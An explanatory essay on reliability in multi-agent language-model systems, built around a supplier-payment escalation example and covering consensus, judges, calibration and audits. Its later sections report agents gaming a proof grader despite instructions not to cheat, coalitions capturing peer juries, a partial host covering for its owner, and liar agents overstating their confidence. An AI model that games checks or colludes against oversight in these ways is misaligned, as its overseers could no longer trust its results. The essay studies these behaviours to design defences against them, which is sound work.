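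Only 41.6% of 600 runs with no liars present ended in valid agreement. The rate was 67.4% for Qwen3-14B and 15.8% for the smaller Qwen3-8B. Groups of four reached valid agreement in 46.6% of runs, and groups of sixteen in 33.3%. Warning Qwen3-14B that liars might be present lowered its rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though there were none.

When Berdoz and colleagues added between one and four liars to eight honest agents, the honest agents rarely settled on an invalid number but usually ran out of time. That failure to agree would be enough to leave a supplier unpaid, even though these liars were weaker than the ones Lamport and colleagues considered, because they had to send everyone the same message and couldn't invent extra identities.

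Both models are small, and each set-up had only 25 runs. But with no liars, a simple program can solve this task in one round by having every agent adopt the lowest number proposed. It seems better to use language models to gather evidence and leave the counting to ordinary code.

### How six faulty agents out of seven can seem harmless

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a method called CP-WBFT succeeded with six faulty agents out of seven, a fault rate of 85.7%. The classical limit for a group of seven is two faulty agents.

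In CP-WBFT, each agent gives an answer and a confidence score. It switches to a neighbour's answer if the neighbour's score is higher, and the group then picks the answer with the highest average confidence. The score is either a number the model gives when prompted or the output of a probe, a small classifier that estimates from the model's internal activations whether its answer is right.

The six "Byzantine" agents were ordinary models, weaker than the seventh. They tried to answer correctly, followed the procedure and didn't lie about their confidence. For each test, the researchers also chose ten questions that the stronger model usually got right and the weaker one often got wrong.

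With the probes, one agent in seven was right at the start. When every agent could communicate with every other, all seven were right at the end, both on mathematics problems and on a test of safe responses. Asking the models for their confidence worked less well. With this method, the agents' average accuracy on the mathematics problems rose from 70% to 90%. The starting average implies that the supposedly faulty agents were already right about two-thirds of the time. On the safety test, average accuracy rose from 26% to 30%, and in some networks it fell.

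This does not contradict the classical limit, which concerns what can be guaranteed in every case when agents may do anything, including lie about their confidence. Zheng and colleagues instead measured accuracy on ten questions. If the group can reliably tell who is right, one right agent is enough, however many others are wrong.

CP-WBFT's success therefore depends on the quality of the confidence scores. The researchers trained the probes on answers already marked right or wrong, and the probes need access to each model's internal activations, which a company usually lacks for agents that somebody else runs. In wider tests, the probes classified 84% to 95% of answers correctly, so the perfect scores on ten chosen questions are unlikely to generalize.

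Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested the effect of agents lying about their confidence. They used the version of CP-WBFT that asks agents to state their confidence as a number, and had the liars give wrong answers and always report a confidence of 1.0. In one test on common-sense questions, a single liar among seven agents cut the average accuracy of the four strongest from 85% to 17%. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, three liars cut the accuracy of four GPT-5.6 Sol agents from 100% to 10%.

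### Letting the receiver or a panel judge

Lee and colleagues propose Self-Anchored Consensus, a method in which each agent uses its own model to rate its own answer and every answer it receives. Because the receiver does the rating, a liar can't raise its rating by claiming to be certain. Each agent discards up to *F* of the lowest-rated answers, but only those rated below its own, where *F* is the number of bad neighbours it is prepared for. It then revises its answer using the rest, and the group repeats the process for several rounds. The agents need enough connections that discarding *F* messages never splits the group.

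In the test with three liars, this method kept the GPT-5.6 Sol agents at 93%, far better than 10%. But these agents had been right every time before they consulted anyone, so they would have done better to ignore their peers. A plain majority vote on the first answers would also have done better, since four of the seven were right.

In other tests, agents benefited somewhat from listening to their peers. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, small strong agents improved from 68% to about 71%, and weak ones from about 43% to between 55% and 60%. But the liars in these tests only repeated a weaker model's wrong answers and did not try to persuade. Lee and colleagues also note that an overconfident agent may give right answers low ratings and discard them.

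*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025) describes DecentLLMs, a system in which worker agents answer a question independently and a separate panel of evaluator agents scores every answer on five criteria. The system combines the scores using a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' scores. Extreme scores pull this point much less than they pull an average.

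One of Jo's examples shows why this is useful. Eight honest evaluators gave the best answer between 66 and 100 points and a liar's answer between 0 and 39. If six dishonest evaluators joined them and gave the best answer 0 and the liar's answer 100, the liar's answer would have the higher average score, 55.8 to 50.7. The best answer would still have the higher median total score, 74 to 38.5, even though an ordinary median is simpler than the method Jo used.

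Jo's system withstood six dishonest evaluators but failed against seven, although the eight honest ones were still a majority. A likely reason is that the dishonest evaluators gave identical scores while the honest ones disagreed.

DecentLLMs chose a correct answer to 71 of 100 difficult questions. Jo compares this with 64 and 50 for two systems in which a leader proposes an answer and the others vote on it, but Jo did not run those systems and assumed that the leader would propose an answer of a certain rank. Most of the evaluators were also much stronger models than the workers, and the liars' answers contained advertisements and altered numbers, which are easy to spot.

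Self-Anchored Consensus and DecentLLMs both need a judge that can tell a good answer from a bad one by reading it. A model can judge a mathematical proof this way by working through the steps, but not a supplier's account number. For an account number, the judges would have to score each peer's source instead of its answer.

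## When disagreement should go to a higher authority

If the payments agent has asked its peers and still doubts that the supplier has changed banks, it can escalate the question to the company's financial controller. Escalation resembles another check, except that the agent must carry out the controller's decision even if the controller is mistaken. With an ordinary check, such as a phone call that seems odd, the agent can discount the result and keep looking.

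### The escalation rule

Let *e* be the cost of using the authority, including the delay. As with a fallible check, let *m* be the chance that the authority rejects a true claim and *f* the chance that it accepts a false one. The agent should escalate when the best decision it can make without help has a higher expected loss than the authority's price plus the authority's mistakes:

the smaller of (1 − *p*)*A* and *pR* > *e* + *p* × *mR* + (1 − *p*) × *fA*

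If the authority is always right, the last two terms are zero, and the agent should escalate when *p* is between *e*/*R* and 1 − *e*/*A*.

Suppose the controller is always right and consulting it costs 5. A false acceptance still costs 100 and a false rejection 10, so the agent should escalate when *p* is between 0.50 and 0.95. Suppose also that the prior is 0.7, as in the earlier case of an urgent request, and that the agent asks three peers who are each right 80% of the time and err independently.

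| Answers | Probability | Loss if the agent pays | Loss if it refuses | Loss if it escalates | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 confirm | 0.993 | 0.7 | 9.9 | 5 | pay |
| 2 confirm, 1 denies | 0.903 | 9.7 | 9.0 | 5 | escalate |
| 1 confirms, 2 deny | 0.368 | 63.2 | 3.7 | 5 | refuse |
| 3 deny | 0.035 | 96.5 | 0.4 | 5 | refuse |

Disagreement alone is therefore not a reason to escalate. The peers are split two to one whether two deny the change or two confirm it, but after two denials the expected loss from refusing is less than the cost of the controller's time, so the agent should refuse. The agent may also need to escalate when the peers agree. If *A* were 10,000, the expected loss after three independent confirmations would still be about 67 from paying and 9.9 from refusing. Both exceed the cost of the controller's time, so the agent should escalate.

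The best decision without help may include another check. From 0.903, a phone call to the supplier has a full cost of 3, and asking more peers at 0.5 each brings the expected loss down to about 2.4. Both are better than asking the controller, which costs 5. The agent should escalate when no such options are left, for instance because the supplier's office is closed and the invoice is due today.

An agent should consult a controller less often if the controller is sometimes wrong. With a 5% chance of error in either direction, the range of probabilities in which the agent should escalate shrinks from 0.50–0.95 to 0.69–0.94. After the 2–1 vote, escalating would then have a total expected loss of about 5.9, still below the 9.0 for refusing. Refusing would be better only if the controller were wrong more than about 21% of the time.

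A company can estimate *e* from its own records. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, multiplies the time reviewers spend by their hourly pay, then picks the threshold with the lowest total cost on past cases. Counting only reviewers' time leaves out the harm caused by delay, which for the payments agent may be a late fee.

The amount of work left also matters. The threshold given earlier from *Knowing When to Ask for Help* applies to an agent at its last step. If finishing the task alone would take work worth *w*, and an error would cause a loss of *L*, the threshold rises by *w*/*L*. If the authority is right 95% of the time, *e* is 5 and *L* is 100, the agent should hand over when its chance of success is below 0.90 with no work left, or below 0.95 with work worth 5 left. An agent that already expects to fail should therefore hand over early. But a little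 more work, like one more question to a peer, may settle the doubt, so it is sometimes best to wait longer than this threshold suggests.

### When a unanimous vote needs escalating

Now suppose the three peers always make the same mistakes, perhaps because they run the same model and have read the same letter. Their three confirmations then count as one vote, so *p* is again 0.903 and the agent should escalate even though nobody has disagreed. An agent that escalates only when peers disagree would never escalate the mistakes these peers share.

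Most groups are somewhere between independent peers and perfect copies. Under the beta-distribution model used earlier for three correlated peers, the agent should escalate unanimous confirmations when the correlation between the peers' errors exceeds about 0.47. The average correlation among Kohli's nine models was 0.39, but the most similar pair was well above 0.47.

Kohli's results also show how many errors would be caught by escalating whenever peers disagree. The nine models were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 main test items and wrong on 29 of those. They were split on the other 681, and the majority was wrong on 251. Escalating every split vote would therefore have sent 90% of the majority's errors to an authority, but it would also have meant escalating two-thirds of all the items. Disagreement is a useful warning, since a split majority was wrong four times as often as a unanimous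 one (37% against 9%), but a unanimous answer can still be too unreliable to act on. If the payments agent's peers were wrong in 9% of their unanimous confirmations, paying on their word would have an expected loss of about 9, and the agent should escalate all of those confirmations too.

All nine models were wrong on 51 items, and on 22 of those they disagreed with each other. No method of choosing among their answers could have found the right one on those 22, but an authority with its own information could have.

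Discussion can remove disagreement without removing the error, which makes disagreement a less reliable warning sign. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had three models from different developers debate multiple-choice questions over four rounds. The models ended up unanimously agreeing on a wrong answer for 23.9% of the questions on which they had first disagreed. A system that looks only at the final vote would treat these as its safest cases. The payments agent should therefore record its peers' first answers and use those to decide whether a case was disputed.

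### Auditing cases on which everyone agrees

Some systems treat agreement as final. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes one in which an automated judge and a human reviewer label each sampled conversation separately. If they agree, their answer becomes the official label. If they disagree, a senior reviewer decides after seeing both labels and the judge's reasoning. This is a sensible use of the senior reviewer's time, but it can't catch errors that the judge and the first reviewer both make.

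The usual remedy is to send the authority a random sample of the unanimous cases as well. The sample has to be random because cases with a shared error can't be distinguished from the other unanimous cases.

*Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed financial language models, used two models, DeepSeek and Claude, to judge the same 3,000 responses. They disagreed on 252. A human who saw neither verdict labelled all 252, plus another 252 on which the judges agreed. Each agreed case in the sample represented about 11 in the full set, so the researchers weighted the two groups accordingly. DeepSeek matched the human on 91.4% of all responses and about three-fifths of the disputed ones. These figures imply that the human disagreed with both judges on roughly 6% of the cases where they agreed. Because agreed cases were so common, that 6% made up more than half of DeepSeek's errors,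 and reviewing only the disagreements would have missed them.

Other audits have found fewer hidden errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), an expert reviewed 400 product labels that an automated pipeline and most of a panel of models had agreed on. The expert overturned 12 of the 300 labels that had split the panel and none of the 100 that the panel had backed unanimously. Finding no errors in 100 labels is encouraging, but it is still consistent with a true error rate of up to about 3%.

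*On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) reports an audit of labels for a cybersecurity benchmark. Two rounds of review by language models agreed on 1,400 tasks, and experts settled the 107 on which they differed. Human reviewers then examined 90 of the agreed tasks without seeing the existing labels, and changed two labels. Both were in a category that was deliberately over-represented in the sample, so the estimated error rate for all 1,400 tasks was 0.85%, lower than the sample's 2.2%. The researchers do not treat 0.85% as an upper limit, because categories with no errors in the sample may still contain some.

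The payments agent can work out how large a sample it needs. If each escalation to the controller costs 5, paying on a unanimous confirmation is better than escalating only if such confirmations are wrong less than 5% of the time. If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of 59 audits without an error would be less than one in twenty. The company could therefore start by escalating every unanimous confirmation, and let the agent pay without escalating once 59 audits had found no errors. Those audits would cost 295, about as much as three stolen payments. The company should keep auditing a smaller share after that, since the peers may change models or a thief may find a new kind of forgery.

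An audit won't catch errors that the auditor shares. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined how other language models had judged 84 cases that one automated judge had gotten wrong with high confidence. Those models repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected. A stronger model may therefore be a poor auditor for a weaker one, and a controller who only rereads the forged letter may be a poor auditor too.

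### Disagreement about facts and about priorities

When peers disagree, the agent has to choose between gathering more evidence and calling a human. In *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, Wawer and Chudziak (June 2026) base this choice on whether the agents reasoned alike and whether they reached the same conclusion. Their method turns each agent's written reasoning into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then averages the similarity between every pair. The reasoning can be similar or different, and the conclusions can be the same or different, which gives four states, each with its own default response.

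| Agents' reasoning | Agents' conclusions | Default response |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | Same | Act automatically |
| Different | Same | Act, and keep a record of the different reasons |
| Different | Different | Gather more context, or deliberate again |
| Similar | Different | Call a human |

If agents reason differently and reach different conclusions, they have probably read the case differently, and a missing fact may settle the disagreement. If they raise the same considerations but still disagree, they may be weighing them differently, and another fact is less likely to help. Other rules override these defaults, so a high-risk or legally sensitive case goes to a human even if the agents agree, and a disagreement about a low-risk case may not be worth a human's time.

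The supplier case can produce both kinds of disagreement. Suppose one peer wants to pay because it has read the supplier's letter, while another wants to refuse because it knows the supplier denied the change in a phone call. They have seen different evidence, so the payments agent should get the record of the call. Now suppose both peers have seen all the evidence and put the probability at 0.93. One thinks a stolen payment would cost the company 100, which makes the probability required to pay 0.909, so it would pay. The other thinks the theft would cost 200, which raises the required probability to 0.952, so it would refuse. Their dispute is about *A*, and the controller is the one entitled to decide how much risk the company will take.

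In October, *Knowing When to Escalate* (Wawer and Chudziak, 2026) tested whether the four states predict which cases divide people. It used 1,000 comments from a collection of possible hate speech that includes each human reviewer's rating. Five copies of OpenAI's small GPT-5.4-Nano model, each told to stress a different concern, such as psychological harm, free expression or the law, decided whether to keep or remove each comment. The copies counted as agreeing if at least four made the same decision.

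Each method had to flag the quarter of comments on which human reviewers disagreed most. Its score is F1, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of targets found, and runs from 0 to 1. Flagging everything would score about 0.40. The four-state method scored 0.59, compared with 0.51 for a method that measured only how much the agents' reasoning differed and 0.50 for one that used only their votes. A classifier trained on 200 comments with known human disagreement scored 0.56. Results were similar with two other models, at 0.57 and 0.58. But when all five copies had the same instructions, the score fell to 0.50 and the advantage disappeared.

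The table shows the average human disagreement in each state, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the results of a smaller check on 600 comments in the June paper.

| Agents' reasoning | Agents' conclusions | Comments in October | Human disagreement, June | Human disagreement, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Same | 197 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Similar | Same | 41 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Different | Different | 635 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
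| Similar | Different | 127 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

People disagreed most when the agents reasoned alike and reached different conclusions, as Wawer and Chudziak predicted. But the gap between the two kinds of disagreement is small (0.03 in June and 0.08 in October), so it is weak evidence for treating them so differently. Wawer and Chudziak also didn't send any comments to human moderators or gather context for them, so the study doesn't show that either response improves decisions. People may disagree about a comment because it is unclear or lacks context, as well as because their values differ.

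More surprisingly, people disagreed far more when agents agreed for similar reasons than when agents agreed for different reasons. Yet the scheme acts automatically when agents agree for similar reasons, and keeps no record of those reasons. There were only 41 such comments in October and 24 in June, so the exact figures are uncertain. But they fit what one would expect from correlated peers, so the payments agent should be more willing to audit a unanimous vote when all the reasons are similar.

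### Calibrating the threshold on human decisions

The escalation rule needs an accurate *p*, and a model's own judgment about when to escalate is a poor substitute. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) gave eight models decisions such as predicting whether a lender had approved a loan, and told them how accurate the prediction was likely to be. They estimated the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time. It was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. For two other models the estimate exceeded 100%, so they would usually escalate even a prediction that was certain to be correct. A company that switched models could unintentionally change how often its payments agent escalates.

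Stating the costs helped some models. When a wrong action cost four times as much as escalating, a model should have acted only if its chance of being right was above 75%. GPT-5-mini made the right choice 65% of the time when the costs weren't mentioned, 76% when they were, and 87% when it also reasoned for longer. Qwen3.5-9B improved only with both the stated costs and longer reasoning, from 62% to 79%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then trained Qwen to write out the expected-loss calculation, after which it made only one error in all the tests. But when they withheld the accuracy figure, Qwen made one up and was right only about 84% of the time, so the hard part is getting a trustworthy probability.

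One way to set the threshold for escalating is to use cases that humans have already decided. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) does this for models that judge which of two answers a person would prefer. Its method guarantees that the model will agree with humans at a chosen rate, such as 90%, on the cases it decides itself.

The method starts with about 500 cases for which the human preference is known. The model judges each one and gives a confidence score. The method then applies a very high confidence threshold, such as 0.999, and counts how often the model disagreed with humans on the cases above it. Because a small sample may show little disagreement by luck, the method calculates the highest disagreement rate reasonably compatible with that count. If this rate is within the target, the method lowers the threshold a little and repeats the test. It stops when the rate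 exceeds the target and keeps the last threshold that passed.

Suppose the target is 90% agreement and the company accepts a 10% chance of missing it because the calibration sample is unrepresentative. If 50 cases are above a threshold, the model may disagree with humans on at most one of them (2%). If 200 cases are above it, the model may disagree on at most 14 (7%). More cases make the estimate more reliable, so the observed disagreement rate can be closer to the 10% limit.

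Jung and colleagues scored a model's confidence by showing it example judgments from several human annotators, one annotator at a time, and averaging its answers. This roughly halved the gap between GPT-4's confidence and how often it agreed with people. They then arranged three models in order of price. The cheapest judged each case first and passed it to the next model if its confidence was below its own threshold. If the most expensive model, GPT-4, wasn't confident either, the system gave no verdict.

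The researchers tested the system on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. They set a target of 85% agreement and repeated the test with 1,000 random divisions of the data. The system met the target in 91.0% of the divisions, in line with the guarantee. It gave a verdict on 63.2% of cases, and GPT-4 made only 17.5% of those verdicts. Trusting GPT-4 whenever its raw confidence exceeded 0.85 met the target in 0.1% of the divisions. Choosing the threshold that appeared to meet the target on the calibration cases, without allowing for chance, met it in 54.4%. Human reviewers agreed with one another on 82% of the cases the system declined and 90% of those it decided, so the cases it declined were harder for people too.

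The guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the calibration cases. It held when Jung and colleagues calibrated on answers from one set of chatbots and tested on answers from others, but a thief who studies the payments agent could make new cases differ much more. The guarantee also covers only average agreement. If 97% of requests were genuine, an agent that approved every one would meet a 95% target while letting every theft through. Strict targets also require many examples. To certify 98% agreement at the same 10% risk, the company would need at least 114 past cases with no errors.

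Several later papers build on this method:

- *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) trains a better confidence score for the same cascade and meets the target more reliably on four datasets.
- *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) extends the guarantee from pairs of answers to longer lists by first narrowing each list to a shortlist.
- *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) has an unsure model search the web for evidence before it gives up and flags the case for a human, which fits the rule that cheaper checks should come before escalation.

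Calibration can work with fewer examples if the goal is more modest. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) used a fast, inexpensive judge called JEV and escalated its less confident verdicts to OpenAI's GPT-6. They fixed the confidence threshold before testing it on 1,610 new pairs of answers. The system escalated 31% of the pairs and was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the fee. When they chose a threshold by its average result on about 100 labelled cases, the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy was 45%. Allowing for an unlucky sample cut that risk to about 5%. On two harder kinds of question, where JEV trailed GPT-6 by 14 points, the system escalated 74% of pairs and matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly. This saved only a quarter of the fee, but it shows that the system properly escalated more often when the first judge was weaker.

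Wang and colleagues apply a related method to groups. They average the probabilities that the debating agents give to each answer, then use past cases to find a cut-off that the right answer nearly always exceeds. In a new case, the system acts if only one answer is above the cut-off. If several are, it sends them to a human, and if none are, it refers the case for full review. With a cut-off of 0.15, for example, the system would pay the supplier's new account if the averages were 0.9 for that account and 0.1 for the old one, but would send both options to a human if they were 0.8 and 0.2.

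With a cut-off designed to keep the right answer on its list 95% of the time, the system flagged 81.9% of the 586 cases in which the agents agreed on a wrong answer. It would have acted on the unanimous mistake in the other 106 or so. The system acts when only one answer is on the list, but the 95% applies to all cases together, not to those cases alone. Wang and colleagues report that simple cut-offs on the group's top probability caught wrong agreement about as well. The more elaborate method adds a formal guarantee and a shortlist for the human.

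### Letting the two sides confer first

Before a dispute reaches the authority, the two sides can try to resolve it themselves. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) tested this with pairs of models and a much weaker model as the judge. It used 620 expert-level questions on which the two models had independently given different answers, exactly one of which was right. For up to five rounds, each model read the other's argument, identified the crux (the specific premise or step they disagreed about) and either kept its answer or adopted the other's. The judge then read the discussion and chose an answer.

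Averaged over three sets of questions, two pairs of models and two judges, the judge was right 62.1% of the time after the models discussed the question collaboratively, and 49.2% after a debate in which each model had to defend its first answer throughout. The judge was right 57.0% of the time after reading two independent arguments, and 19.6% with no help.

The judge added very little. The models reached agreement in 607 of 619 discussions, and in one set of tests the judge accepted their answer in 605 of those 607. The result therefore depended on which model persuaded the other. Sometimes the model that had been right gave way, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap.

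Always siding with the stronger model of each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time, slightly better than discussion. Discussion beat that policy for GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 (67.6% against 64.9%) but did much worse for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 (56.5% against 64.4%). Jiang and colleagues also ran a fairer test on questions chosen so that each model was right about half the time. Accuracy after discussion averaged about 59%, so discussion helped identify the right answer. On the hardest questions, however, GPT-4o and Claude reached only about 35%, worse than choosing at random between their first answers.

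The benefit also depended on how capable the judge was. In further tests with GPT-4o and Claude, collaboration beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges, but debate was about three points better with stronger ones. A capable judge can learn from seeing both sides argued in full, which it doesn't see when the discussion ends in agreement. Jiang and colleagues also assume that both models are honest. A dishonest model could pretend to be persuaded, or refuse to give way until the honest one did.

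For the payments agent, conferring is most useful for finding the fact a disagreement depends on. Two peers might discover that theirs depends entirely on whether the person who signed the supplier's letter still works there, which the agent could settle with one call. If it can't, it should give the controller that question, along with both peers' first answers and the evidence for each. Agreement that brings no new fact shouldn't change the agent's odds, so it shouldn't cancel the escalation either. In these tests, when peers disagreed at first and then agreed, their final answer was still wrong more than a third of the time, and paying on those odds would cost far more than asking the controller.

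## Who decides escalated disputes, and how escalation fails

Instead of the financial controller, a company could give the final word on supplier accounts to a stronger language model, an agent appointed as arbiter, a jury of agents, or a mechanical verifier (a program that applies a fixed test). They can all be wrong, and one side of a dispute may be able to capture them (gain control of the verdict).

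### Comparing the authorities

| Authority | What it can know | Cost | How it can be wrong | How someone can capture it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, such as the controller | The company's priorities, and whatever a phone call can establish | High, and often slow | Haste, or reliance on the same forged letter | Impersonation or pressure |
| Stronger model | General knowledge, and whatever the agents send it | Low | Errors it shares with the agents | Malicious instructions in the documents it reads |
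| Arbiter agent | The agents' evidence, and the results of its own tests | Low to moderate | The errors of any single model | Control by an owner with a stake in the dispute |
| Jury of agents | What all the jurors know | Several times that of one agent | Correlated errors | A coalition that supplies most of the jurors |
| Mechanical verifier | Only what its test measures | Very low once it exists | Gaps in the test | Exploiting a gap |

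The most important difference between authorities is whether they can get information the agents don't have. Suppose two of three independent peers have confirmed the supplier's new account, so the change is 90.3% likely to be genuine and refusing it has an expected loss of 9.0. A controller could phone the supplier at a cost of 5. If the controller errs 1% of the time in either direction, the total expected loss falls to 5.2. A stronger model might cost only 0.1, but its only evidence is the supplier's letter. If it rejects 10% of genuine changes and accepts 80% of false ones, the total is 8.7, barely better than refusing. A bank service that compares the supplier's name with the name on the new account might also cost 0.1. If it rejects 10% of genuine changes but accepts only 5% of false ones, the total is 1.5. These error rates are invented, but they show how a simple program with its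 own source of information can produce a lower loss than a much more capable model without one.

An arbiter agent works best when it can test the claim itself. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 open-source software projects for vulnerabilities and review one another's findings, and a separate arbiter made the final decision. An arbiter can test a reported vulnerability by running the code, but it can't check an account number that way.

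### Complaints that nobody read

Agents can exploit a mechanical verifier's mistakes very quickly, even though it may seem the hardest authority to corrupt because nobody can bribe or flatter it. *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (Google DeepMind, 2026) describes this problem.

The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how DeepMind asked 100 agents running its Gemini 3.1 Pro model to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in Lean 4, a language that lets software check proofs. The agents could post on a public board and send private messages. When the automatic grader accepted a proof, the system added it to a shared library for everyone to study. The instructions forbade cheating and said that any agent that tried it would get no credit.

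The agents solved 37 problems with valid proofs in the first 57 minutes. Then one discovered that the grader accepted certain invalid proofs. Others found its submissions in the library and copied the method, and 27 minutes later the group had used it to get the remaining 34 problems marked as solved.

Of the 38 agents that noticed the cheating, 24 refused to join in, nine exploited the flaw readily, and five exploited it after first holding back. The other 62 never noticed. The instruction not to cheat may have influenced some of the 24 that refused, although The Next Web concludes that the instruction "failed entirely".

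The 24 agents also tried to stop the cheating. One audited the library, warned three peers privately and said it would prove nothing more until the organisers restored the contest's integrity. Another confirmed the flaw in a test file, declined to exploit the flaw, posted a public warning and filed a bug report. Others demanded that the organisers take credit away from the cheats and reopen the problems. The agents thought their feedback channel reached the organisers, but nobody monitored it during the run, and the researchers read the complaints afterwards.

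The agents had noticed the problem, gathered evidence and reported it, so the escalation failed only at the last step. Their complaints were about the grader, which was also the only working authority. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, quotes the paper's explanation that agents had no built-in way to dispute a claim, remove a fraudulent proof from the library or punish an offender.

The lack of a response also encouraged more cheating. After seeing others submit invalid proofs without consequence, one agent reasoned that the warning in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff". That inference was sound, since nobody was enforcing the rule. Each problem also closed permanently once the grader accepted a proof, so an honest agent that waited for the organisers to act lost its chance at the remaining problems.

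Monitoring the channel might not have been enough, because someone who read it once an hour could have missed the whole episode. Pausing new credit automatically would be faster, and a sudden jump in solving speed could trigger the pause. The group had been solving a problem about every 92 seconds, but once the cheating began it solved one every 48 seconds, even though the remaining problems were probably harder. Complaints could also trigger a pause, but a dishonest agent might file false ones to delay its rivals. This would be harder if each complaint had to include a test that anyone could repeat.

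DeepMind's researchers argue against treating the episode as merely a faulty grader, because agents will often find new flaws faster than people can patch them. They draw on the political economist Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities manage shared resources to argue that the agents needed rules they had helped to make and sanctions that increased with the seriousness of the offence. Cutting off communication would have been a poor solution, because the shared library that spread the cheating also let honest agents discover it. The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs.

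### Juries with the power to punish

A second DeepMind paper, *AI Agents Can Self-Govern*, posted on 4 December 2026, tested what happens when agents can impose sanctions. According to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries*, the researchers again used 100 agents and 71 conjectures, this time in more than 200 simulations under 37 sets of conditions. Most agents ran newer models, Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Argon.

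When the agents had no means to govern themselves, fraudulent proofs made up 44% to 50% of the library. Given those means, they retracted every fraudulent proof and expelled every offender in the tests without punishing any honest agent, though nobody had specifically told them to monitor one another. The second result is better evidence for sanctions than a comparison with the earlier study, because the two studies used different models.

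The peer juries stopped working when about half the agents formed a dishonest coalition, which could then take over the juries and use them to remove honest agents. The table shows why a coalition of that size is dangerous. It gives the chance that the coalition controls a jury, assuming the system picks jurors at random from a large population and the majority decides.

| Coalition's share of agents | Jury of 5 | Jury of 15 |
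|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 40% | 32% | 21% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 68% | 79% |

A larger jury protects honest agents only while they are the majority. Early verdicts can also affect later ones by changing who is left to serve. If a coalition of 50 in a group of 100 expels ten honest agents, its share rises to 56%, and its chance of controlling the next jury of five rises from 50% to 60%. Honest agents can gain an advantage in the same way, so whichever side wins the first few cases may end up controlling a group that started evenly divided.

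If half the population is in the coalition, requiring four votes out of five to convict would cut the coalition's chance of expelling an honest agent from 50% to 19%. But two coalition members could then block any conviction, and 81% of juries would have at least two.

Choosing jurors from outside the dispute is a better solution. EconoTimes reports that independent juries and designated "police" juries resisted takeover better than ordinary peer juries. A coalition gains nothing by recruiting more of the agents in a dispute if none of them can become jurors. It may still try to corrupt the jurors directly, which is easier with a small permanent panel because there are fewer jurors to corrupt.

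The sanctions probably worked so well partly because jurors could examine a suspicious proof and see what was wrong with it. A jury in the supplier case would have no such proof, and could expel an honest purchasing agent that had passed on a forged letter. A company should therefore decide separately whether the account number is false and whether the agent is honest, and require more evidence to expel an agent than to stop a payment.

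### An authority with a stake in the dispute

An authority can be biased without being captured from outside if it belongs to one of the parties. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) simulated a society of agents from several organisations, in which one organisation could run the central host that enforced the rules. This protected everyone while the host was honest. When the host's organisation cheated, the host let 71 of that organisation's crimes through, upheld none of the 42 complaints against its agents, and upheld all 55 of its false reports against innocent agents. The other agents did not protect themselves.

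This host's verdicts depended on who was accused, so they were not evidence of what had happened. An agent that knew this should have given them a likelihood ratio of about 1. It might still have had to obey them, so the authority must be chosen before a dispute begins.

In another part of the study, criminal agents targeted the agents that had reported them. The runs were short and used a single model, and the researchers had prompted the main offender to commit crimes, so the results are weak evidence of how often agents would retaliate on their own. But a company can protect against retaliation fairly easily by hiding the complainant's identity from the accused.

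In the supplier case, the head of purchasing may know the supplier best, but is a poor choice to decide whether the purchasing agent made a mistake. The controller is a better choice because they have less of a stake in the outcome. A complaint about the controller should go to someone else, such as an auditor, and the payments agent needs to know in advance who that is.

### Approvals passed on by other agents

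Suppose the purchasing agent writes, "The controller has approved the new account." If the purchasing agent has no authority to approve the change itself, its message is only an unverified report that the controller approved it. The controller may have approved a different account, refused, or never heard of the request.

Passing an approval through another agent weakens it as evidence. Suppose the controller approves 95% of genuine changes and 5% of false ones, so an approval has a likelihood ratio of 19. If the prior is 0.9, an approval directly from the controller raises the probability that the change is genuine to 0.994. Now suppose the purchasing agent correctly reports the controller's decision 80% of the time, whatever the decision was. It will report an approval for 77% of genuine changes and 23% of false ones. The likelihood ratio falls to about 3.3 and the probability to 0.968,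 below the accept line of 0.98.

Even strong evidence that the account is genuine doesn't give the payments agent permission to use it, since the company may require the controller's approval for genuine changes too. The simplest solution is to ask the controller to confirm the approval through a channel the purchasing agent doesn't control. This should take the controller much less time than making a new decision. The signed approvals in Ghosh's protocol would also work if they name the account and the amount.

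An agent can hold real authority if it was delegated by someone entitled to delegate it. For example, the controller might let the purchasing agent approve changes for suppliers that receive less than $500 a month. The purchasing agent still can't raise its own limit or give another agent a power it doesn't have itself. If five agents in a chain each report that the next one had permission, that permission must still trace back to the controller.

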